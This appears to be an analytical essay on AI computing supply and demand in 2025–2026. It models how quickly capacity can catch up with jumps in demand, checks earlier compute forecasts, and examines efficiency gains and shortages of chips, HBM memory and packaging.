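Some jumps in demand only bring that expected growth forward. Suppose cloud companies have ordered enough hardware for capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, and a new model attracts two years' worth of the expected users overnight. Demand rises almost twelvefold, then stays flat while the hardware arrives. Supply catches up after two years without any extra orders. The trend formula describes this case well.

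If demand jumps beyond the expected growth, the scheduled deliveries don't help, because users are already waiting for that capacity. Only extra orders can meet the additional demand, and those take the full lead time. They also have to be very large. Capacity that grows 2.6-fold a year will be almost seven times its present size in two years. If demand is then double what the industry planned for, the industry will need extra capacity equal to almost seven times today's total, on top of what it had already ordered.

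The two calculations aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The first extends a growth rate that depends partly on lead times, because companies can't add capacity faster than they can build it. If construction slowed down, both estimates would get longer.

The shortage of 2026 is a rough check on the lead times. H100 rents began to climb after October 2025, and GPU rents started to fall about 13 months later, in November 2026, though late that month they were still well above their September level. That timing is roughly what we'd expect if cloud companies reacted to the first signs of scarcity by starting data centers that took a little over a year to build. But growth in AI spending also slowed during the year, so we can't separate the effect of new supply from that of weaker demand using this episode alone.

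### When demand keeps growing after the jump

Real demand rarely jumps once and then stays flat. If it jumps *k*-fold and afterwards grows *d*-fold a year, it reaches *k* × *d*ᵗ times its starting level after *t* years, while capacity reaches *g*ᵗ. The two meet after

*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*/*d*)

years, and only if *g* is greater than *d*. For a tenfold jump, the formula gives these times:

| Yearly growth in demand after the jump | Capacity grows 2.6-fold a year | Capacity grows 3.4-fold a year | Capacity grows 4.6-fold a year |
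|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 4.2 years | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
| Twofold | 8.8 years | 4.3 years | 2.8 years |
| Threefold | never | 18 years | 5.4 years |
| Tenfold | never | never | never |

"A few years" fits the top two rows and part of the third. In the rest of the table, the answer depends mainly on how much faster capacity grows than demand, and nobody knows either rate precisely. If demand doubles every year, the wait is about four years when capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and almost nine when it grows 2.6-fold. Both capacity figures are recent estimates.

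No market grows tenfold a year for long, and a worsening shortage would raise prices and drive some users away. "Never" here means that supply can't catch up until demand growth slows.

A burst of growth can therefore have much the same effect as a single jump. How long capacity takes to catch up depends more on what demand does after the burst than on how steep the burst was. Suppose supply and demand start in balance, and for two years demand grows tenfold a year while capacity grows 3.4-fold a year. Demand is then 100 times its starting level and capacity almost 12 times, so demand is 8.7 times capacity. If demand then stops growing, capacity catches up 3.8 years after the burst began, the same time it would take after a one-off hundredfold jump. If demand instead keeps doubling every year, capacity catches up about six years after the burst began.

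The formula also requires *d* and *g* to measure the same thing. People can only use tokens that providers serve, so if the number of tokens served grew tenfold in a year, the supply of tokens grew tenfold too. Google's token count had been growing at about that rate while Vahdat was planning for only fourfold growth in serving capacity, so those two rates shouldn't be used together in the formula.

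### How earlier forecasts turned out

All of these calculations depend on forecasts of supply, and a few such forecasts are now old enough to check. One accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read April 2025 scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. Its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicted that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

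Dean got this rate by multiplying two other yearly growth rates. Chips would become 1.35 times as powerful for their size, in line with the historical trend, and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Two production steps limited the second rate: making high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which connects the memory to the processor. Dean expected factories to double their raw capacity for both every year but to lose some of the gain because newer designs are harder to make.

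The table compares the forecast with Epoch AI's later counts, in millions of H100e. In the last two columns, the figures for 2026 and 2027 assume that the number of chips sold grows 2.6-fold a year. The range for running chips allows for an installation delay of one to two quarters.

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Chips sold | Chips running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | 20 | 12 to 16 |
| 2026 | 40 | about 50 | about 30 to 40 |
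| 2027 | 100 | about 135 | about 85 to 105 |

The forecast has been very accurate so far. For the end of 2025, it was slightly low compared with the number of chips sold and slightly high compared with the number running. Some of that accuracy was luck, because two errors partly canceled out. Dean estimated that the world had 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's count implies about 7 million, so the forecast started too high. It also had capacity growing too slowly in 2025, by 2.1-fold rather than the threefold that Epoch AI found.

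Dean also expected spending on AI data centers to reach $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The two totals may not cover quite the same things, but buyers seem to have had to spend more than Dean expected to get roughly the computing power in the forecast.

The scenario's publisher, AI Futures Project, also judged growth in computing power to be "mostly on pace" in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), with the possible exception of the largest training run. Progress across all the scenario's quantitative measures was only about 65% as fast as predicted. AI Futures Project was grading its own work, but Epoch AI's separate count supports its finding on the size of the chip stock.

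AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, so there was plenty of room to take capacity from other products. Dean expected that room to run out after 2027 and growth in chip production to slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips kept improving at the same rate, computing power would then grow about 1.7-fold a year, and a tenfold jump in demand would take 4.4 years to absorb, about as long as building a new fab, instead of 1.9.

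Epoch AI's own prediction of a slowdown, from the 2025 essay on lead times, has been less accurate so far. Epoch AI argues that because nobody knows how much a thousandfold increase in computing would earn, investors prefer to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it brings in, and then decide about the next one. It gives the example of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whose attempt to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024 met with disbelief. It expects growth to slow because larger projects have longer lead times, so investors must wait longer for each result.

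In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power, which was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI predicted that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. Lead times grow by a year with each tenfold increase in scale, but the total delay is much longer because each round of investment has to wait for the previous round, which also takes longer.

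OpenAI has instead sped up. Its computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* confirmed in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year, and found that Anthropic's was growing fourfold.

Growth worldwide shows more sign of slowing. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The sixfold growth in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and was unlikely to last, so the drop is weak evidence about lead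 times.

OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the world's supply because they rented hardware that others had built, which avoided the longest lead times. They can keep doing this only while other companies have a large share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the two together used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the industry as a whole. The slowdown may therefore come later than Epoch AI predicted, when the biggest users have little left to rent from others. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 already suggests slightly slower growth. If it reaches 12 gigawatts, its electrical power will have grown about 2.5-fold a year, down from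 threefold.

Other forecasts from the early boom were also too low. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* reviews old predictions about AI hardware. Analysts had expected TSMC to have advanced packaging capacity for 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025, and later raised the estimate to more than 80,000. Nvidia's data center revenue in a single quarter has reached about 60% of what an old forecast predicted for AI computing in all of 2027. Because the article is about forecasts that were too low, it is likely to feature the worst misses, and some forecasts held up well. Hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, in line with an earlier projection, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

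Forecasters have so far underestimated the growth of AI hardware more often than they have overestimated it, which counts in favor of the supply half of the "a few years" estimate. But demand has grown faster than supply. The world's chip stock was close to Dean's forecast at the start of 2026, yet hourly GPU rentals sold out within months.

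## How much new demand can be met without new hardware?

New chips and buildings take years, but companies respond to a jump in demand much sooner. A provider can decide within hours whom to serve and with which model. Within months, it can rent chips that another company was using, or move its own chips from research to serving users. Better software also lets each chip do more work, and some improvements reach every machine in a data center within days.

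### Hours and days: caps, prices and smaller models

The quickest response is to cap use, and capping only the heaviest users can free a lot of capacity. An engineer who uses a million output tokens a day, the average among Meta's staff, uses as much as 100 people who each ask a chatbot for ten 1,000-token answers. But a cap applies regardless of what the work is worth, so it may block a valuable job and allow a trivial one. Higher prices avoid that problem, at least among customers with similar budgets.

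Limits that apply only at busy hours turn away less demand than all-day limits, because some work can wait. If traffic in the busiest hour is 1.5 times the daily average, spreading requests perfectly evenly could let the same chips do 50% more work in a day. Long coding jobs and bulk document processing can move to the night, but someone who needs help with an email in the morning can't wait that long.

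Sending requests to a smaller model can free more. If a provider moves a share *f* of its requests to a model that needs 1/*m* as much hardware for each, the number of requests its chips can serve is multiplied by

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*m*)

Judging by prices, a rack can produce perhaps four times as many tokens with Kimi K2.6 as with GPT-5.5. A provider that moved half of its GPT-5.5 requests to a model like Kimi could therefore serve 1.6 times as many requests, or four times as many if it moved all of them. To serve nearly seven times as many, it would have to move 90% of its requests to a model that needs a twentieth of the hardware.

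Customers also switch models themselves. Fortune (2026) reports Ramp data showing that frontier models' share of American businesses' AI use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. If a frontier token takes four times as much hardware as any other, that shift cut the hardware needed per token by about 9%. The average price businesses paid fell much further, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September.

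A smaller model often handles simple requests as well as a larger one, and users may not notice the switch. On a long agent task, though, a weaker model can fail halfway and have to start again, which uses up some of the capacity the switch was meant to save.

### Weeks and months: other companies' chips

A company that runs out of chips can also look for someone who will give theirs up. The leading AI developers don't use most of the world's supply. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's running total at the end of 2025. In September, Epoch AI published separate estimates for each of them:

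| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the capacity running worldwide if chips took one quarter to install and 51% if they took two. The share is therefore likely, but not certain, to be less than half.

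The other chips are already in use. Epoch AI thinks many of them run openly available models, smaller AI companies' models, and systems for video, biology or robotics. Google assigns about half of its AI computing power to its cloud business. Meta used about half of its own in mid-2025 to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram, and it credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spent watching Instagram videos. A company will give up chips like these only for a high price, and cloud customers have already reserved many of the others under long contracts.

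Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Memphis, shows that large transfers can still happen quickly. The deal also covers part of the neighboring Colossus 2 and costs up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has roughly half the computing power xAI had in total at the end of 2025, and a quarter of what Anthropic had. xAI could spare it partly because it was expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents.

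The price was probably high. If the whole $15 billion were for Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 an hour per H100e, compared with a market rate of $2.35 for a one-year H100 rental in March. Some of the money pays for the Colossus 2 chips, so the actual premium is smaller, but Epoch AI also suspects it is large.

Anthropic's total spending on computing shows how fast one company can expand this way. It was reportedly around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, nearly $10 billion in the third. That is more than a threefold increase in six months, when the world's computing capacity would have grown by about 60% at a rate of 2.6-fold a year. Higher rents account for part of the increase, but Anthropic must also have taken a larger share of the world's chips.

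Such transfers help when one company's users multiply and another's don't, but they add nothing to the world's supply.

Companies can also gain only so much capacity by taking over chips from others. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 20% of the world's running AI computing power at the end of 2025, so taking over all the rest would raise their capacity to only five times its current level. If their share keeps growing by a third each year, it will double in about two and a half years and reach 100% in under six.

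Recent spending fits that rate closely. If a dollar bought as much computing at the end of 2026 as a year earlier, threefold growth in OpenAI's spending and fourfold growth in Anthropic's would raise their combined capacity from 2.9 million to 10 million H100e. Their capacity would grow 3.4-fold, a third more than the world's 2.6-fold growth. Their share of the world's capacity would rise faster if chips got cheaper and more slowly if rents rose. Once this reserve runs low, the labs will depend on new chips, and factories could make some of them on lines that now produce phone processors.

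### Chips that labs use for research

A lab can also move chips from research to inference. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference in 2025, so moving all of its research chips would have roughly doubled its inference capacity, and moving half of them would have added about 50%. Anthropic could have moved a larger share, because it spent more than half of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI.

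AI labs could quickly shift chips from research to inference, because both use much the same hardware. At OpenAI in 2024, most research computing went to experiments rather than to the final training of new models, and experiments are easier to pause than a training run that has been going for months. But pausing experiments delays future models, and a lab that falls behind may lose customers.

Labs also use training to reduce the computing their models need to run. A lab can train a small model for longer, or train it on the output of a larger model, until it performs as well as a bigger one. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* considers a simple case in which ten times as much computing for training cuts the computing needed for inference to a tenth. The total is then lowest when the lab uses equal amounts for each. OpenAI's even split is consistent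 with this, though its research half also includes experiments that the theory leaves out.

The same reasoning gives a surprising answer for a permanent jump in demand. Suppose a lab spends *T* on training, each unit of demand then needs *c*/*T* of inference, and demand is *k*. The total is

*T* + *kc*/*T*

which is smallest when *T* = √(*kc*). If demand rises tenfold, the lab needs only √10, or about 3.2, times as much computing for training and for inference, because the better-trained model makes each request 3.2 times cheaper.

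That is an optimistic version of the trade. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference takes between ten and a hundred times as much training. If it takes a hundred times as much, meeting a tenfold jump in demand requires 4.6 times as much computing. Users also have to wait months for the new model, and shrinking a model too far makes it worse. A lab should therefore borrow chips from research during a brief surge but expect to do more training if the increase in demand is permanent.

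### More work from each chip

Some efficiency gains, such as those from bigger batches and speculative decoding, are available almost immediately. These two gains don't multiply, because both techniques use the same idle arithmetic units. A busy provider has probably already used most of that idle capacity.

Providers can also save computing capacity on agents by reusing stored results for the text that an agent sends again at every step. In AgentX, a benchmark of long coding sessions by Quilici and colleagues, more than 95% of the input is text that the system has already processed. At 95%, a request with 128,000 tokens of input has about 6,400 new ones. The chips still have to keep the old results in memory and read them for each new token, so the request uses more computing capacity than an entirely new one of 6,400 tokens, but far less than an entirely new one of 128,000.

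Lower numerical precision reduces both the memory a model needs and the data its chips have to move. A model usually starts with 16 bits per weight, and careful rounding to 8 or 4 bits causes little loss of quality. A trillion weights take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits and 500 at 4 bits, so the rack can fetch them four times as fast. Kimi's weights are already that compact, so it has little left to gain. Older chips such as the H100 can store weights in 4 bits but must do arithmetic at higher precision, which reduces the benefit.

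Other gains require a new model. In a sparse model, usually called a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts, or experts. Kimi, one such model, needs about a thirtieth of the arithmetic it would need if every token used all its weights. It saves less memory traffic, because the tokens in a large batch go to different experts and the rack still reads nearly all the weights. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that sparse models offered the best value among openly available models at moderate and high cost, while ordinary models were cheaper at the lowest levels of accuracy. They caution that the sparse models were often newer and may have been better for other reasons.

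Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model learns from the large one's answers, which are cleaner training data than raw internet text, and it can match the large model on many tasks with far fewer weights. Of these techniques, distillation best suits a surge caused by a new model, because the provider already has the model it wants to copy. The training still takes chips and time, and the copy is usually weaker on unusual requests.

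### How fast the cost of fixed quality falls

The price of a given level of performance reflects the combined effect of all these techniques. The broadest recent study of that price is *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which Epoch AI published in September. Roodman used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found the cheapest model that could reach a given score at different times since 2023. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08).

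According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of Roodman and Bye (2026), OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, for about $0.30 a question in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question. That fall, equivalent to more than 80-fold a year, was unusually steep. The cost fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

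Costs also fall unevenly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. A provider short of chips therefore can't count on a drop when it needs one.

The price of a given level of performance also falls much faster at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If that's right, part of the early fall reduces profits without freeing any chips.

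Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price, then measured how fast the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. For the best-value models, it fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then considered only openly available models, which can't carry a large markup because any cloud company can sell them, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left about a threefold improvement a year from better algorithms. For GPQA Diamond, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts this at 3.2-fold, with a 90% range from 1.5- to 6.8-fold.

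*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. Using about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models, Zhu estimated that the price of a token from models of equal quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Roodman tracked only the cheapest model at each score, which many customers don't use. Removing benchmarks that models may have seen during training changed Zhu's result by a factor of about 1.6 a year, although the ranking of the models stayed almost the same.

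Evidence from a leading lab also points to rapid algorithmic progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders' estimates had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training.

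Kaplan describes the cost of training, which is only indirectly related to the cost of serving users. The computing needed for training grows with the number of weights a model uses per token, so a model that takes less computing to train is often also cheaper to run. But a lab can also reduce the computing needed for training by using less data, which doesn't make the finished model cheaper to serve.

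### Counting each gain once

It is tempting to combine these figures by multiplication. If costs fall 13-fold a year and inference capacity grows 3.4-fold, the world could apparently serve 44 times as much work of a fixed quality every year. That is too high, because both numbers include better chips. The fall in price has three parts:

*fall in price* = *cheaper hardware* × *better software and models* × *thinner margins*

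Only the middle part lets existing chips serve more users. Epoch AI (2026) finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 to remove this growth gives about 8.7, and multiplying by 3.4 gives about 30 instead of 44.

As a check on the method, the growth in spending times the fall in price should roughly equal the growth in computing power times the software gain. Hyperscalers raise their spending by about 70% a year, and multiplying 1.7 by the 13-fold fall in price gives about 22. The world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, and multiplying that by the 8.7-fold software gain gives about 23.

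Using the faster growth in capacity for agents would again count some gains twice. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) shows that capacity for agents grew 1.8 times as much as computing power. Much of the difference comes from faster memory and better connections between chips. The 49% figure probably doesn't capture those improvements, so they are already part of the 8.7.

The 8.7 figure still includes any fall in profit margins. In Gundlach and colleagues' figures, algorithms and hardware together explain about a fourfold fall in price, out of a total of 5- to 10-fold. The remaining factor of 1.3 to 2.6 could come from thinner margins. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) also lists competition from open models among the causes of falling prices. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr asks how much of the fall comes from investors subsidizing users, which would push margins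 below zero.

The table shows how long it would take to absorb a one-off tenfold jump in demand at different rates of software improvement. Zhu's and Roodman's figures exclude the 49% for hardware but may still include the effect of thinner margins.

| Yearly gain from software and models | No new chips | Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year | Computing power grows 3.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
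| None | never | 2.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 1.4-fold (Zhu) | 7 years | 1.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 3-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |
| 8.7-fold (Roodman) | 1.1 years | 0.7 years | 0.7 years |

The choice of study affects the result more than the double counting does. Absorbing the jump would take 0.6 years at 44-fold a year, about a month less than at 30-fold. Using Zhu's figure instead of Roodman's more than doubles the time.

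The best guide is threefold a year, which comes from the only one of these studies designed to exclude the effects of both hardware and profit margins. Roodman's data give a similar number. Two years after a new level of performance appears, when any early premium has probably gone, its cost is falling 4.7-fold a year. Dividing that by 1.49 to remove the effect of hardware gives 3.2-fold.

At a threefold gain each year, existing chips could absorb a doubling of demand in about eight months and a tenfold jump in about two years. Software would then add about as much capacity as new hardware. But the 90% range for the yearly gain is wide, at 1.5- to 6.8-fold, so absorbing a tenfold jump without new chips could take anywhere from about one to five years.

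These times also assume that software gains are available to meet the jump in demand, but providers already count on those gains to serve the growth they expect, as Google does in its plan for a thousandfold increase.

### Do users spend the savings?

The main objection to these calculations is that users don't stick to a fixed level of quality. When a model gets cheaper, many switch to a larger one, submit longer documents or use agents for harder tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models generate many more tokens before they answer.

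The shift to agents adds to this. Quilici and colleagues report that by April 2026, OpenAI's business customers were spending more on agents than on ChatGPT. If the average request needs three times as much computing as it did a year ago, a threefold gain in efficiency only lets the same hardware serve as many requests as it did then.

Epoch AI accepts part of this objection in an essay on the cost of inference. Reinforcement learning has taught models to do harder tasks largely by working through more steps, and the provider pays for those steps every time. But the cost of any particular task still falls fast. A company that used AI to sort its mail last year can do the same job this year with much less hardware.

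The hardware cost of a fixed task probably fell even during the shortage, for users willing to switch to newer models. The rent of an H100 rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. But if software improves threefold a year, it improves by a factor of about 1.6 in five months, so the cost of the task would have fallen by about 13%.

The objection is therefore much stronger for demand that keeps growing than for a one-off jump. If a hundred million people suddenly wanted the kind of help today's models already give, efficiency gains would make them cheap to serve within a year or two. But those gains alone would not be enough if these people all wanted the best agent available and that agent needed more computing power each year.

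A shortage would also affect these two groups differently. Suppose someone makes ten requests a day, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At September's average price of 68 cents per million tokens, those tokens cost less than $2 a month. An engineer who uses a million output tokens each working day, with 25 input tokens for every output token, uses almost $400 worth a month. If the price of tokens doubled, the first user would pay less than $2 extra a month and the engineer almost $400 extra.

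## How quickly can the supply of chips and memory grow?

Better software gets more work out of existing chips, but growth beyond that requires making more chips. An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. TSMC builds circuits on the wafer over several months, then cuts it into pieces called dies. TSMC or another firm then joins the processor dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a step called advanced packaging. Server makers assemble the finished chips into racks. The scarcest part limits how many racks the industry can build, and which part was scarcest changed repeatedly during 2026.

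### Processors

In March 2026 processors were the main bottleneck, because nearly every new AI chip needed the same 3-nanometer production lines at TSMC. The term "3-nanometer" refers to a generation of technology, not a measurement. Phone and PC makers were the main customers for this process after it started up in 2023. Google, Amazon and Nvidia have since chosen it for their newest AI chips, and many of the CPUs and network chips in the same racks need it too.

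In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that AI takes just under 60% of the process's output in 2026 and model a share of 86% for 2027. That increase would give AI about 1.4 times as many wafers even if TSMC's total output stayed flat. AI couldn't gain that much again this way, because going from 86% to 100% would add only another 16%.

TSMC can't quickly add production lines because it has run out of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house chipmaking machines, and has to construct a new building before it can install more. Chiam and colleagues therefore expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years. Meanwhile, TSMC is pushing its lines beyond their rated capacity, moving some production steps to other fabs, and converting machines from its older 5-nanometer process.

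According to SemiWiki, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that "it takes two to three years to build a new fab" and another one to two years to ramp it up. A fab therefore reaches full output three to five years after construction begins. The table shows when TSMC's new 3-nanometer plants should start production. The April dates come from TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, and the October dates come from the transcript of TSMC's third-quarter results call that 张 published in *台积电法说会*.

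| Plant | Start of production, as of April 2026 | Start of production, as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New fab in Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 | first half of 2027 |
| Second fab in Arizona | second half of 2027 | third quarter of 2027 |
| Another new fab in Tainan | not announced | first half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Japan | 2028 | 2028 |

These plants should reach full output between 2028 and 2030, based on Wei's estimate of the ramp-up time. The extra Tainan fab is due to start production 15 to 20 months after TSMC announced it, sooner than Wei's rule implies. TSMC probably had the site ready, and perhaps part of the building, before it told investors.

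TSMC also expects its yearly capacity on the newer 2-nanometer process to more than double in 2027. At first this will help AI mostly indirectly, because phone makers are moving to the new process and leaving 3-nanometer wafers for other customers, including AI chip makers.

### Memory

HBM is a stack of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, and the same few companies make both. According to Chiam and colleagues, a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory, and the ratio is approaching four with HBM4, the generation that Nvidia's Rubin GPUs use. Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the memory bits the world needs in 2026. That 9% uses more than a fifth of the wafers if each bit takes three times the capacity, and would use more than a quarter at four times.

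Each new generation of AI chip also carries more memory. A Rubin has 50% more HBM than the first Blackwell chips, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, should have about four times as much as Rubin. The research firm TrendForce expects Nvidia to ship about 30% more high-end GPUs in 2026 than in 2025, according to *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？* (蘇, 2026). If Nvidia shipped 30% more GPUs in a year when it also switched entirely from early Blackwells to Rubins, it would need almost twice as many bits of HBM (1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95). If the wafer capacity needed per bit also rose from three to four times that of ordinary memory, Nvidia would need 2.6 times as many wafers.

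Memory makers could switch wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, but they have less reason to than before. HBM used to be much more profitable. By March 2026, ordinary memory had risen so much in price that its profit margins matched or exceeded those on HBM already under contract. Chiam and colleagues expect AI chip companies to have to pay more for extra HBM when they negotiate 2027 prices.

The memory makers don't expect relief soon. Samsung said in July that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). SK Hynix's chief executive said 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*), and in October the company warned that the shortage could persist through 2030. Both companies are spending more on factories, but manufacturing is also getting more complex, which slows new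 capacity (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

### Packaging and assembly

The wiring on an ordinary circuit board is too coarse to carry data between a processor and its HBM fast enough. TSMC's CoWoS packaging process puts the two side by side on a thin layer with much finer wiring. TSMC makes these layers on wafers too, so the industry measures packaging capacity in wafers per month.

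Packaging limited AI chip production earlier in the boom, but by March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described packaging supply as "tight but easing". TSMC had expanded its packaging lines several-fold, and it had no reason to build more than its supply of processors could fill. Packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor had also taken on some of the work, and Amazon and Google were starting to use a rival process from Intel.

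The relief had ended by July, when Wei told analysts in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". Packaging was still in short supply in September, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026). By late October, TSMC was reportedly considering raising packaging prices by up to 20%, and new packaging equipment took eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

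One likely reason is that packages are getting larger, so fewer fit on each wafer. The investment bank Morgan Stanley predicts that demand for packaging wafers will rise from 1.38 million in 2026 to 2.68 million in 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest of a Taiwanese news story, reports that TSMC plans to double its capacity from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028. If capacity grows steadily and reaches that level at the end of 2027, TSMC could package about 2.3 million wafers that year. If it takes until the end of 2028, TSMC could package just under 2 million in 2027. TSMC would meet 73% to 87% of the predicted demand, and other companies would have to package the rest.

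Packaging is still much quicker to expand than processor production. An eight-month wait for equipment is long for packaging, but a new fab takes years to build.

Assembling the racks is quicker still, because it needs neither a fab nor a cleanroom. The usual problem is a missing part, since a rack with 72 GPUs is useless without its CPUs, memory and network links. On TSMC's October call, an analyst pointed out that lasers for networking were in short supply. CPUs may also run short, because AI agents need more of them than chatbots do, and TSMC makes most of the advanced ones with the same technologies as AI chips. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC was dividing its wafers among customers to keep the numbers of CPUs and AI chips in balance.

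### Taking wafers from smartphones

The quickest way to make more AI chips is to use wafers that would otherwise go into phones. Smartphone makers were due to get 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving 25% of them to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7 chips. Moving 5% would yield about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs.

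For comparison, Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025, nearly all of them that year. If it sold 30% more in 2026, that would be about 4.4 million, and another 0.7 million would add 16%. Nvidia also sells other high-end GPUs, so the 0.7 million would be a smaller share of its total, but each Rubin is more powerful than the chips it replaces.

If the extra Rubins added 20% to the AI computing power sold worldwide in a year, and the world's total would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold, the total would end the year about 12% higher than it otherwise would have. That equals only about six weeks of normal growth.

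The estimate of 0.7 million may be too low, however, because it works out at only six or seven GPUs per wafer. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest size that chipmakers can print, and a Rubin has two dies close to that size. Even if a third of the dies were faulty, one wafer would provide enough for about 20 GPUs. Chiam and colleagues may have set aside some wafers for the CPUs and network chips that go with the GPUs, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. At 20 GPUs per wafer, moving a quarter of the phone wafers would yield about 2 million Rubins, equal to about four months of growth.

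Even 0.7 million Rubins would need memory that takes as much wafer capacity as about 1.3 billion gigabytes of ordinary memory, if HBM takes four times as much capacity per gigabyte. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, equivalent to 1,152 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Each pair of GPUs also shares a CPU with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which adds 768 gigabytes per GPU and brings the total to 1,920.

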